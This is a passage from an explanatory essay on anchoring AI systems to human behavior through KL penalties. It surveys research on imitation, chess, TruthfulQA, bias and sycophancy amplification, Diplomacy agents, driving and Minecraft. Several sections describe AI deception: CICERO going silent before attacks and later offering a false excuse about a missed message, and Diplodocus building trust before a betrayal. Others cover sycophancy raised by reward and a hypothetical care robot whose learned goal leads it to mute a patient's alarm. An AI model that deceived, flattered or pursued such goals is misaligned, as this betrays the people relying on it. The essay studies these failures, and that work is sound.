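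or 88 nats over a day of 50 calls. If the assistant asked every time, the day's total would be 115 nats. If it never asked, the total would be only 5.3. Making the mistake universal therefore takes about a twentieth of the divergence needed to eliminate it.

With a budget of 20 nats per day, the assistant could not reduce its forgetting below 55%. The same budget would let it do something daily that human agents do on one day in a hundred million.

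A fixed penalty is less of an obstacle to correcting a mistake if the mistake lowers the reward. Forgetting to ask falls to 10% once asking earns 4.4 · λ more reward than not asking, which is 0.44 units at λ = 0.1. Random slips are even easier to remove, since eliminating one that occurs in 1% of calls adds 0.01 nats per call to the divergence from the human model.

These figures assume that every agent forgets 90% of the time. The total penalty is much smaller if a tenth of the agents always ask and the rest never do, provided β's context includes the day's earlier calls. Asking on the first call then raises the probability β gives to asking on later ones, as with the unchecked invoices, so asking on every call adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole day. The penalty therefore discourages correcting an error much more when everyone makes it than when some people reliably avoid it.

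### A robot that copies the failures

An imitator that lacks some human ability may do worse than the people it copies. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise, the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. But its owner wants it to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does.

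The argument uses the reverse direction, KL(robot‖human), as the usual penalty does. A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, while any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite. The forward divergence, KL(human‖robot), is infinite for every option because the robot never stacks the blocks quickly, so it gives no reason to prefer failure. If the robot could manage a quick stack once in a thousand trials, the forward divergence would slightly favor failure, at 6.36 nats if the robot failed the rest of the time and 6.51 if it failed 5% of the time and otherwise stacked slowly.

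Ke and colleagues favor the reverse direction for learners that can't copy everything demonstrators do, because a driver who always passes the tree on the left is at least safe. The robot also settles on one mode of human behavior, but the only one it can reproduce is the failure.

A real β would probably give slow stacking a small probability. If that were one in a million, slow stacking would become the more common result only if success earned at least 10.8 · λ more reward than failure. At λ = 0.1 that is 1.08 units, so a clear reward for a standing tower could solve the problem. Christiano also suggests falling back on maximization, for example by having a person rate how well the robot reproduced the intended behavior. That gives up the copycat's appeal, that it would never do anything its user wouldn't do.

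The answer also depends on how the engineers describe behavior. If they record only whether the tower stands, a slow success counts as the same act as a quick one, and the best imitation succeeds 95% of the time. Engineers can easily see that speed doesn't matter much when stacking blocks, but they would find it much harder to list the differences that don't matter between two pieces of medical advice.

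Christiano expected most realistic systems to fall short of exact imitation in any rich domain. To get better demonstrations, he suggested letting the demonstrator use other AI systems as assistants, but this could widen the gap because the imitator then has to match the person and the assistants together.

### When individual mistakes cancel

A model that imitates many people can also outperform any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games played on Lichess. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and never gave the models the rules or the board position.

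They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move about as often as the players did, while near zero it almost always chooses the most likely one. With the temperature near zero, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split among twelve different mistakes, with 5% making each one. The best move is still the most common one, so a model that always plays the most common move gets this position right. The researchers prove that, if every player faces the same positions and contributes equally to the data, imitation alone can't beat the best player, because the players' average is never better than the best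 of them. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where players blundered.

Canceling mistakes in this way also moves the system away from β. Always playing a move that 40% of people choose adds 0.92 nats, so a game with 38 such decisions would add 35 nats. A tight budget would therefore limit this improvement too.

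The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay its demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices vary less, and they found less variety in that model's training games, at least in common positions. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one.

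Now suppose that the 60% who go wrong in the chess position all make the same mistake. That mistake becomes the most likely move, so a model at low temperature plays it every time. Voting then raises the error rate from 60% to 100%, whereas it would cut the rate to zero if people made different mistakes. The increase in errors requires less divergence than the reduction, 0.51 nats instead of 0.92.

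Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied both situations with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. But Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so the majority answer can be wrong. Their model could still outperform every expert if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. In the knuckle example, it therefore matters whether people who know the evidence write about the subject more often than people who repeat the warning.

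### Falsehoods that models learned from people

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability in the text the model learned from. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the main test, each model gave its most likely answer, as in the chess experiment, and for this question that answer was the superstition.

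The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The gap is hard to interpret because the participant could use the internet. While writing about half of the questions, the researchers also removed those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the score doesn't measure how often GPT-3 repeated falsehoods in general.

The effect of model size is better evidence for imitation. Larger models were generally less truthful, but they did better on similarly worded questions about ordinary facts, so the wording was probably not the main problem. The larger models had probably learned human text better, including its misconceptions.

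Newer models do much better. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human performance at choosing between a true answer and a common false one. Larger models no longer did worse, even among those trained only to predict text. But chat models scored well above pure text predictors of similar general ability, which suggests that training after the imitation stage contributed a lot.

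Some of the high scores may come from the way the answers are written. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that isn't given the question and uses only six features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negative words. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. True answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a "no" or a "not", so a model could score well above chance from wording alone. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that leading models rely on wording. Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 questions on which the classifier's accuracy is close to chance. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one.

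### What later training does to inherited mistakes

Reward can correct a human mistake only if the people or programs that assign the reward recognize the mistake. Raters usually notice slips, and they tend to mark down conduct they condemn, even if they sometimes do it themselves. They are much less likely to penalize an error they share.

Some evidence suggests that tuning shifts models from predicting what people do towards predicting what people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 text predictors and their tuned versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The untuned version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. People in these games bluff and retaliate, and the researchers argue that tuning makes a model predict the fairer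 conduct that raters like.

That would be encouraging if the aim is behavior people endorse, but the study measured predictions about other people, and a model's own conduct may differ. "Normative" can also mean either what is rational in game theory or what people consider ideal. In single-round games, the tuned versions predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few people would call their ideal.

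Studies find that later training can worsen human cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 biases with pairs of prompts that differed only in a biasing detail. A score of 1 means the strongest human-like bias, 0 means none, and negative scores mean the opposite tendency. The table shows three of these measures before and after tuning on written examples of instructions and answers, without any reward.

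| Bias | OLMo-7B before | OLMo-7B after | T5-11B before | T5-11B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The biases were almost absent before tuning. To test whether the instruction examples caused them, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the examples between the two models. Across the 32 biases, models with the same original training resembled each other more than models tuned on the same examples did. The original training on text apparently left tendencies that tuning brought out. If so, a developer who finds little bias in β can't conclude that a model tuned from it will have little.

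The results vary by bias and by model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes earlier work in which some intuitive errors of the first GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. It also describes a comparison of eight biases in which two models trained to reason at length resisted misleading framing better than other models, but had no similar advantage on the remaining biases. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports a study in which models recommending treatment were often more biased than practicing doctors.

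When raters share the demonstrators' error, the reward reinforces the error already in β. Suppose the insurer's raters also overlook the question about illnesses, and score calls that skip it 0.1 units higher because they are shorter. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy skips the question in 96% of calls, up from 90% under β. Its divergence from the human agents is only 0.03 nats per call.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this process for sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. As with the hotel's manipulators, agreeing answers become more common whenever their average of exp(reward/λ) exceeds that of the other answers, which can happen if raters like to see users' opinions confirmed. The change is small when β almost always or almost never agrees. If every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than the others and λ is 0.1,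 a 50% share of agreeing answers rises to 73%, but a 1% share rises only to 2.7%. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored the two kinds of answer differently, and the difference predicted which way the model's behavior would drift.

Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in β, but the model keeps the sycophancy it inherited. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a broader approach, changing the training objective so that ratings that probably reflect a cognitive bias have less influence. Both approaches require designers to decide which human tendencies count as errors.

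Deciding which human habits a model should keep can be difficult. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so choosing which ones to keep is an ethical choice. One example is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that language models showed this tendency more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that fine-tuning caused both tendencies. Hardly anyone would defend advice that depends on how a question is phrased, but many philosophers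 hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On their view, some of what the study counts as bias is sound moral judgment.

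## Evidence from games and driving that closeness to human play shapes strategy

A system anchored to human behavior picks up people's useful habits as well as their mistakes, and some of those habits are useful only because other people share them. Driving on the right, for example, is safer only where everyone else does too. The strongest evidence for anchoring comes from games and simulated traffic, where success depends on what others will do. In these settings, penalizing a system for departing from human behavior has changed its strategy as well as its style, and has sometimes made it stronger.

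Respecting people's interests means passing up gains that come at their expense. A system can work well with people (coordination) or choose as they would (resemblance) without doing this. A con artist, for example, coordinates smoothly with the victim and acts much like an honest friend. Nearly all the experiments below measured coordination, resemblance or skill rather than respect for people's interests.

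### How an anchor selects a convention

Engineers often train game-playing systems by *self-play*, in which a system plays against copies of itself. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that, on average, doesn't lose to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why this guarantee fails when players must also cooperate. Many ways of cooperating may work equally well among copies, and people may use only a few of them. They give the example of language, where a system that learned to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not arrive at English.

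Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each earns a reward of 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Copies of a driving policy trained from scratch may settle on either side. Now suppose training also penalizes departures from human drivers, 99% of whom keep right. As long as both sides earn the same reward, the best policy under this penalty also keeps right 99% of the time, however weak the penalty. Any tendency to keep right then makes the right side earn more, so the cars settle on the right.

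It takes a stronger penalty to break a bad convention that the copies have already adopted. Against a partner that always keeps left, keeping left earns 1 more unit of reward, which multiplies the odds of keeping left by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2, those odds become 148 to 99, so each car keeps left only 60% of the time. That shrinks the advantage of keeping left, and further training brings both cars back to the right. At λ = 0.1, the odds of keeping left are more than 200 to 1, and the wrong convention persists. A weak penalty can therefore keep a system following the human conventions it starts with, but may not bring it back once it has abandoned them.

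### Search that predicts people better than imitation does

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the idea to planning. In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores possible continuations of the game. It spends most of its effort on moves that have turned out well so far or that a guiding model considers likely. When the guiding model is an imitation of human players, the search approximately maximizes

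expected result − λ · KL(β‖π).

This is the forward direction, which protects common human moves and only mildly discourages strange ones. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked move matched the one a person played.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
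| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but well above the margin of error of about 0.1 points. The search also made the models much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy and still predicted human play better than it did.

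Good players look several moves ahead, and a model that only imitates their moves does this poorly. Jacob and colleagues note that the strongest of the chess models played hundreds of rating points below the people it had learned from. Adding search made up some of that difference and improved predictions most for the strongest players, who probably plan the most. After an adjustment to the search's final probabilities, its whole distribution of moves also fitted human play better than the imitation model's, so KL(demonstrators‖π) was smaller than KL(demonstrators‖β). Here π got closer to people by moving away from β, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' coin example, where π was identical to β and infinitely far from people.

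Reward had this effect because the players were trying to win and the search maximized winning. The hotel's clerks were mostly trying to inform customers, but the reward counted bookings. The chess and Go results are good evidence of resemblance to human play, and they suggest that a reward can reinforce the demonstrators' purposes when it measures what they were trying to achieve. The results don't test coordination or respect for others, since a chess player has no partner and owes the opponent nothing beyond obeying the rules.

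### Planning in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone does so without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and must signal their intentions through their moves.

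For this game Jacob and colleagues developed *piKL*, which plans each turn in four steps:

1. It draws up to 30 likely moves for each player from an imitation policy trained on human games.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each combination of moves would be for each player.
3. The program simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player's policy shifts towards moves that would have done well against the others' earlier choices, and towards moves that β considers likely.
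4. The program averages each player's policy over the rounds and plays from its own average.

In the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues use, the policy in each round is proportional to

exp{[value(a) + λ · ln β(a)] / (κ + λ)},

where value(a) is the average result of move a so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as the rounds go on. When κ reaches zero, the expression becomes β(a) · exp(value(a)/λ), the familiar formula for reweighting. The difference from the earlier examples is that the other players are adjusting too, so the value of a move depends on what everyone else is likely to do.

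The objective, value − λ · KL(π‖β), uses the reverse KL divergence. Jacob and colleagues chose this direction because it simplified the mathematics and programming, and they found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little for their purposes. Average scores would show little of the difference between forms, which lies mostly in acts that people almost never commit.

They also proved that the long-run divergence from β is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. With a maximum score of 1, this bound is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. The bound is too loose to explain why the program played like a person, so the evidence for closeness has to come from the experiments.

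At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Two earlier agents trained by self-play predicted people poorly, with accuracies of 29.1% and 37.8%.

The search without a penalty also chose only among moves the imitation policy had proposed, but its play was less human-like. Excluding moves people rarely make was therefore not enough to keep the play human-like. The penalty also had to influence the choice among moves people do make, where most of a player's strategy lies.

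These games tested coordination with programs, not people. In a mixed group of eight programs, piKL averaged 32.9% of the points, and the next-best program, a search without a penalty, averaged 31.3%. The difference was not much larger than the margin of error.

### Playing with people who don't know which player is the machine

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the idea with human players. Their algorithm, *DiL-piKL*, gives players different values of λ. A player with a high λ stays close to the human model β, while a player with a low λ pursues the best result. The algorithm plans as if the other players could have any of these values, then plays a low-λ strategy itself. The team used it in self-play training to produce two versions of an agent called Diplodocus.

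After the first turn, Diplodocus played with λ, the weight on the penalty for departing from human play, set to 0.0001. At that weight, the penalty for always making a move that people make once in a million turns is only 0.0014 points, when a whole game is worth 1. The penalty therefore hardly constrained the agent's own choices in the final step of planning. The model of human play shaped strategy mostly through the agent's predictions of other players' moves, and through training with partners that behaved somewhat like people.

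In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one program. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. Each program played 50 games. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Rank by rating, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with an anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with an anchor, including freer partners | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
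| BRBot | Trained to beat the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is clearer and bears directly on conventions. DORA had used no human data to reach superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, where it needed no allies, but it was an ordinary player in games with six people. One expert who reviewed its games thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, and another thought it attacked too many players at once.

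Starting from human play was not enough either. Another program, DNVI, began training from an imitation of human play but had no penalty for moving away from it. Its average score in a population of other programs was 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. DNVI got worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High kept most of its accuracy as its score rose.

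This tournament is this section's best evidence for coordination because the partners were real people who could react. It doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing the agent's own moves, since Diplodocus also had a better model of other players than DORA did. The two effects are hard to separate in any game where the right move depends on what others expect.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

The same problem arises in driving, where the stakes are higher. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in self-play favors one side of the road over the other. Cars trained only with copies of themselves may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

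Human-regularized PPO trains an imitation policy β on 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trains a driving policy π by self-play with a small penalty on KL(β‖π), the forward KL divergence between the two. The reward is 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise. The main result, a 93% success rate with 3% of cars colliding, comes from the 200 traffic scenes used for training, with the system driving every car. In 10,000 new scenes, the system drove one car among replayed recordings of human drivers. That car reached its destination 76% of the time and collided 14.7% of the time, compared with 67% and 27.3% for a car trained without the penalty. The imitation policy collided about as often as the car trained with the penalty, but reached its destination only 44% of the time.

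In a later and much larger experiment, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave each system 20 billion steps of practice, equal to about 63 years of driving. They again penalized KL(β‖π), and subtracted 1 from the reward when a car collided or left the road. The table gives the percentage of new scenes with each kind of failure. The bottom row shows a separate model that learned mainly by imitation, with a final stage of training to keep it close to the recordings.

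| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions beside replayed drivers | Of these, the car's fault | Off the road beside replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, none | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
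| Imitation, 52 days | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Training the car to stay close to a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving cut the car's at-fault collisions by two thirds. On its own, the imitation policy completed only 37% of the scenes without a collision or leaving the road, while the car trained with it as an anchor completed 97%. This fits the argument from conventions, because learning which side of the road people use takes much less data than learning to drive well.

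But the anchored car also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes it completed safely hardly changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. Thirty hours raised that share to 97.6%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had seen a similar rise in cars leaving the road when they strengthened the penalty, and thought the cars were copying some of the imitation policy's bad actions.

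A collision counts as the car's fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the car is moving towards it. With 30 minutes of data, other collisions rose from about 0.6% to 1.3% of scenes, so total collisions fell by less than at-fault collisions, from 2.7% to 2.0%, with overlapping margins of error. The extra collisions may happen because replayed drivers follow their recorded paths and can't brake to avoid hitting a slower car.

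The anchored car drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the car without an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning gives more weight to early rewards, which encourages rushing, while people want to arrive on time rather than as fast as possible. In videos, the anchored cars left longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections.

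More cautious driving, rather than shared conventions, could explain part of the improvement. Anchored copies collided with each other less than unanchored copies did, even though unanchored copies also share conventions. A second comparison better supports the argument from conventions. In 200 difficult scenes, an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% beside replayed people, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% beside cars that followed simple programmed rules. Anchors trained on other amounts of data also helped more beside the replayed people. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-based cars could brake.

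The study also separately measured how closely each system resembled human drivers. On a standard score for realistic driving, the system without human data got 0.680, the one with a 30-minute anchor got 0.725, and the model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving got 0.755. Although the imitation model resembled human drivers most closely, it caused more than twice as many collisions when driving beside them as the anchored system did.

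Fewer collisions are good for other people, but they aren't evidence that the car respects others, because each collision also lowers the car's own reward. A better test would be whether the car makes someone else brake hard or wait when that saves it time. Simulations that replay recorded drivers can't test this, because those drivers don't slow down in response to the car.

The measure of collision severity has a similar gap because it mainly reflects the danger to people inside the controlled car. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, but the threshold applies to the change in that car's own speed. By the study's formula, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 15 meters per second slows by only 0.8 meters per second, so the measure would count the collision as minor.

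### A Minecraft agent with nobody to coordinate with

Staying close to human play can also shape strategy where conventions don't matter. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an imitation policy on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things. They then gave an agent ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and rewarded it for each item along the way.

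They penalized KL(β‖π), again the forward direction, to keep the agent from losing skills. Smelting iron, for instance, brings no reward until the agent has found wood, stone and iron ore. While the agent is still learning to chop trees, training can erase what it learned about furnaces from the videos. The penalty preserves that knowledge until the agent can use it to get reward.

The best agent learned from all the videos, then from videos of the early part of the game, and finally from reward. Baker and colleagues compared it with people who had the same goal and the same ten-minute limit.

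| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started with random behavior got almost no reward. Another started from the same early-game model but had no penalty. It learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the model could already obtain before reward training. It stopped improving after about 100,000 of the roughly 1.3 million planned games, even though Baker and colleagues had tried five learning rates and kept the best.

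The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as the penalty. An agent that went straight from training on all the videos to reward training learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but never to smelt iron. It reached a reward of about 13, compared with 25 for an agent that had extra training on early-game videos in between. Baker and colleagues think the model trained on all the videos smelted iron too rarely for reward training to find and reinforce it. The early-game videos were already part of the larger collection, so giving more weight to some demonstrations, without adding new human behavior, was enough to open up a strategy the first agent never reached.

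Baker and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the differences are large. They measured skill and did not test whether the final agent still played like a person. They reduced the penalty throughout training, to about a seventh of its original weight by the end, so that the agent could eventually maximize reward however far that took it from human play. A designer who wanted the penalty as a safeguard would not weaken it this way. The score also does not depend on how the agent obtains its items, so an agent that took supplies from a village would earn the same as one that gathered them in the wild.

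### Conventions of trust, and their use in betrayal

Diplomacy is a better test of respect for others because allies can gain by betraying each other. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review games by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three said they would most like to work with a version of Diplodocus, though they disagreed about which version. Their reasons had little to do with kindness. One preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because its reasons for switching alliances looked predictable and might be exploitable. The same expert described Diplodocus-High as "very much in it for itself". Another praised Diplodocus-High for sparing weak allies that it could easily have attacked.

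Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related system at Meta, gives a more troubling example in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He was playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home territories, which players often treat as an act of war. The program then made a series of moves, such as repeatedly supporting his units, that had no tactical use but that players read as offers of friendship. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

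This account doesn't show whether the friendly moves were preparation for the attack. One expert reviewer thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, so it may have planned to cooperate until a better opportunity appeared. In either case, the attack worked because the program's signals meant something to a human player. Training a system to stay close to human play teaches it how people cooperate, including what makes them lower their guard. DORA had never learned those signals and would have found it harder to win his trust.

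Diplodocus adopted human signals but not human caution. Zijlstra recalls that as England it once abandoned its whole homeland, then recaptured it and finished in a strong position. As Germany it built a navy and left its western border weak, relying on France not to attack. Experienced players avoid such gambles. Dharna and colleagues attribute them to training that maximizes the average result, whereas people give more weight to the worst case. The low λ in Diplodocus's own planning probably contributed, since it put only a small penalty on departures from human habits.

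In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, a related system for the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. CICERO planned with a version of piKL, so it also used a reverse KL penalty. The people it imitated were playing a game in which lying is allowed and betrayal is normal.

CICERO's designers tried to keep its messages consistent with the moves it planned, so according to Zijlstra it rarely lied about what it was going to do. They had a strategic reason for this, since other players soon stop believing someone who lies often. But when CICERO planned to attack a player, or do something else the player would resent, it usually stopped sending messages. It still generated honest messages, but a filter rejected them because sending them would have hurt its position.

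If CICERO needed the same player again, it often apologized on the next turn and claimed that it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time. Players frequently accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with CICERO, which had meanwhile improved its position. Zijlstra suspects that the excuse came from the training data, where people often say something similar after a silence.

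Some people who gave this excuse had missed a message, while others were lying. Staying close to a model of human behavior doesn't separate the honest uses from the dishonest ones, and CICERO's silence wasn't caused by an overlooked message. The honesty check apparently missed the excuse because it compared messages with planned moves, and the excuse was about the past. Staying close to human behavior still excludes messages people wouldn't send, since people do give this excuse, but here the excuse no longer serves the purpose it had for an honest player.

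Zijlstra knew the system well but gives no figures for how often any of this happened. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that CICERO can win most games, but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the study, mastering the game would require consistency between words and actions, as well as skill in persuasion, deception and negotiation. CICERO's wins are therefore not good evidence that it cooperated well, let alone that it cared how its allies fared.

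None of this makes CICERO worse than the people it learned from. Diplomacy players expect betrayal and forgive it after the game, so a faithful imitation of them should sometimes betray its allies. A fair test would compare how often the program and human players attack an ally in positions where attacking would help but people usually hold back. Average scores can't replace this test, because a well-timed betrayal raises them. Overall accuracy in predicting human moves can't either, because such positions are a small share of the game, and a program could match people almost everywhere else while betraying every ally who trusted it.

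## Whether matching behavior brings human motives with it

An ally in Diplomacy may keep an agreement out of loyalty, or while waiting for the right moment to break it. Both make the same moves until that moment, so a system that learns to match the moves could end up with either motive. The same problem affects any imitation of people. An imitation that picks up people's reasons should keep acting well in situations the record doesn't cover, but one that picks up only the outward pattern could act there on any motive that fits the recorded behavior.

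### Goals that fit the same record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how much an observer can learn about people's goals by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, which includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns those wants into a policy, p(R), which is all the observer sees.

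Any reward function can then explain any behavior. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is usually not the true one. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, and another describes a person who wants, at each moment, exactly what they are already doing. Both require little more than a description of the behavior itself. A believable explanation is longer because it must specify which acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect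 was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what those people really wanted has to account for that difference too.

Every explanation of a person's behavior also has an opposite that is about the same length and predicts the same behavior. In the opposite explanation, everything the person wants is reversed, and they reliably choose whatever serves those reversed wants worst.

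The claim that believable explanations are longer is a conjecture, and comparing their lengths depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. The result that any goal fits any behavior doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. Yet people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone.

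An imitator can repeat recorded behavior without working out anyone's goals, but problems arise when it meets a new situation. Suppose a care home trains a robot on records of its night nurses, who walk to a patient's room when the bell rings and otherwise stay at the desk. The records fit a goal that gives 1 point for helping a patient in need, but they also fit one that gives 1 point for stopping the bell. Both goals subtract 0.1 points for walking to the room.

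| Situation | Options | Points if the goal is help | Points if the goal is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell rings | go / stay | 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 |
| No bell | go / stay | −0.1 / 0 | −0.1 / 0 |
| Bell rings, and the desk has a mute button | go / mute | 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 / 1 |

The record contains only the first two situations. A robot with either goal matches the nurses on every recorded night, with a KL divergence of zero. When the care home installs a mute button, the robot whose goal is quiet presses it and leaves the patient on the floor.

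The mirror-image explanation describes a nurse who wants patients neglected but always does what serves that wish worst, and it predicts the right act even with the mute button. A robot that only copied this nurse would be harmless. But if engineers extracted her goal and gave it to a better planner, the new robot would neglect patients effectively. Matching behavior can therefore be enough for safety until someone improves the system's planning.

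### How training fills the gaps

A network's behavior in situations outside its training data depends on which of the rules that fit the data its training tends to find. Zack Davis's first dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), includes an encouraging example. A small network trains on 80% of the 3,481 addition problems modulo 59, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It then correctly answers the 696 problems left out of training, even though there are more than 10^1,200 possible ways to fill in those answers.

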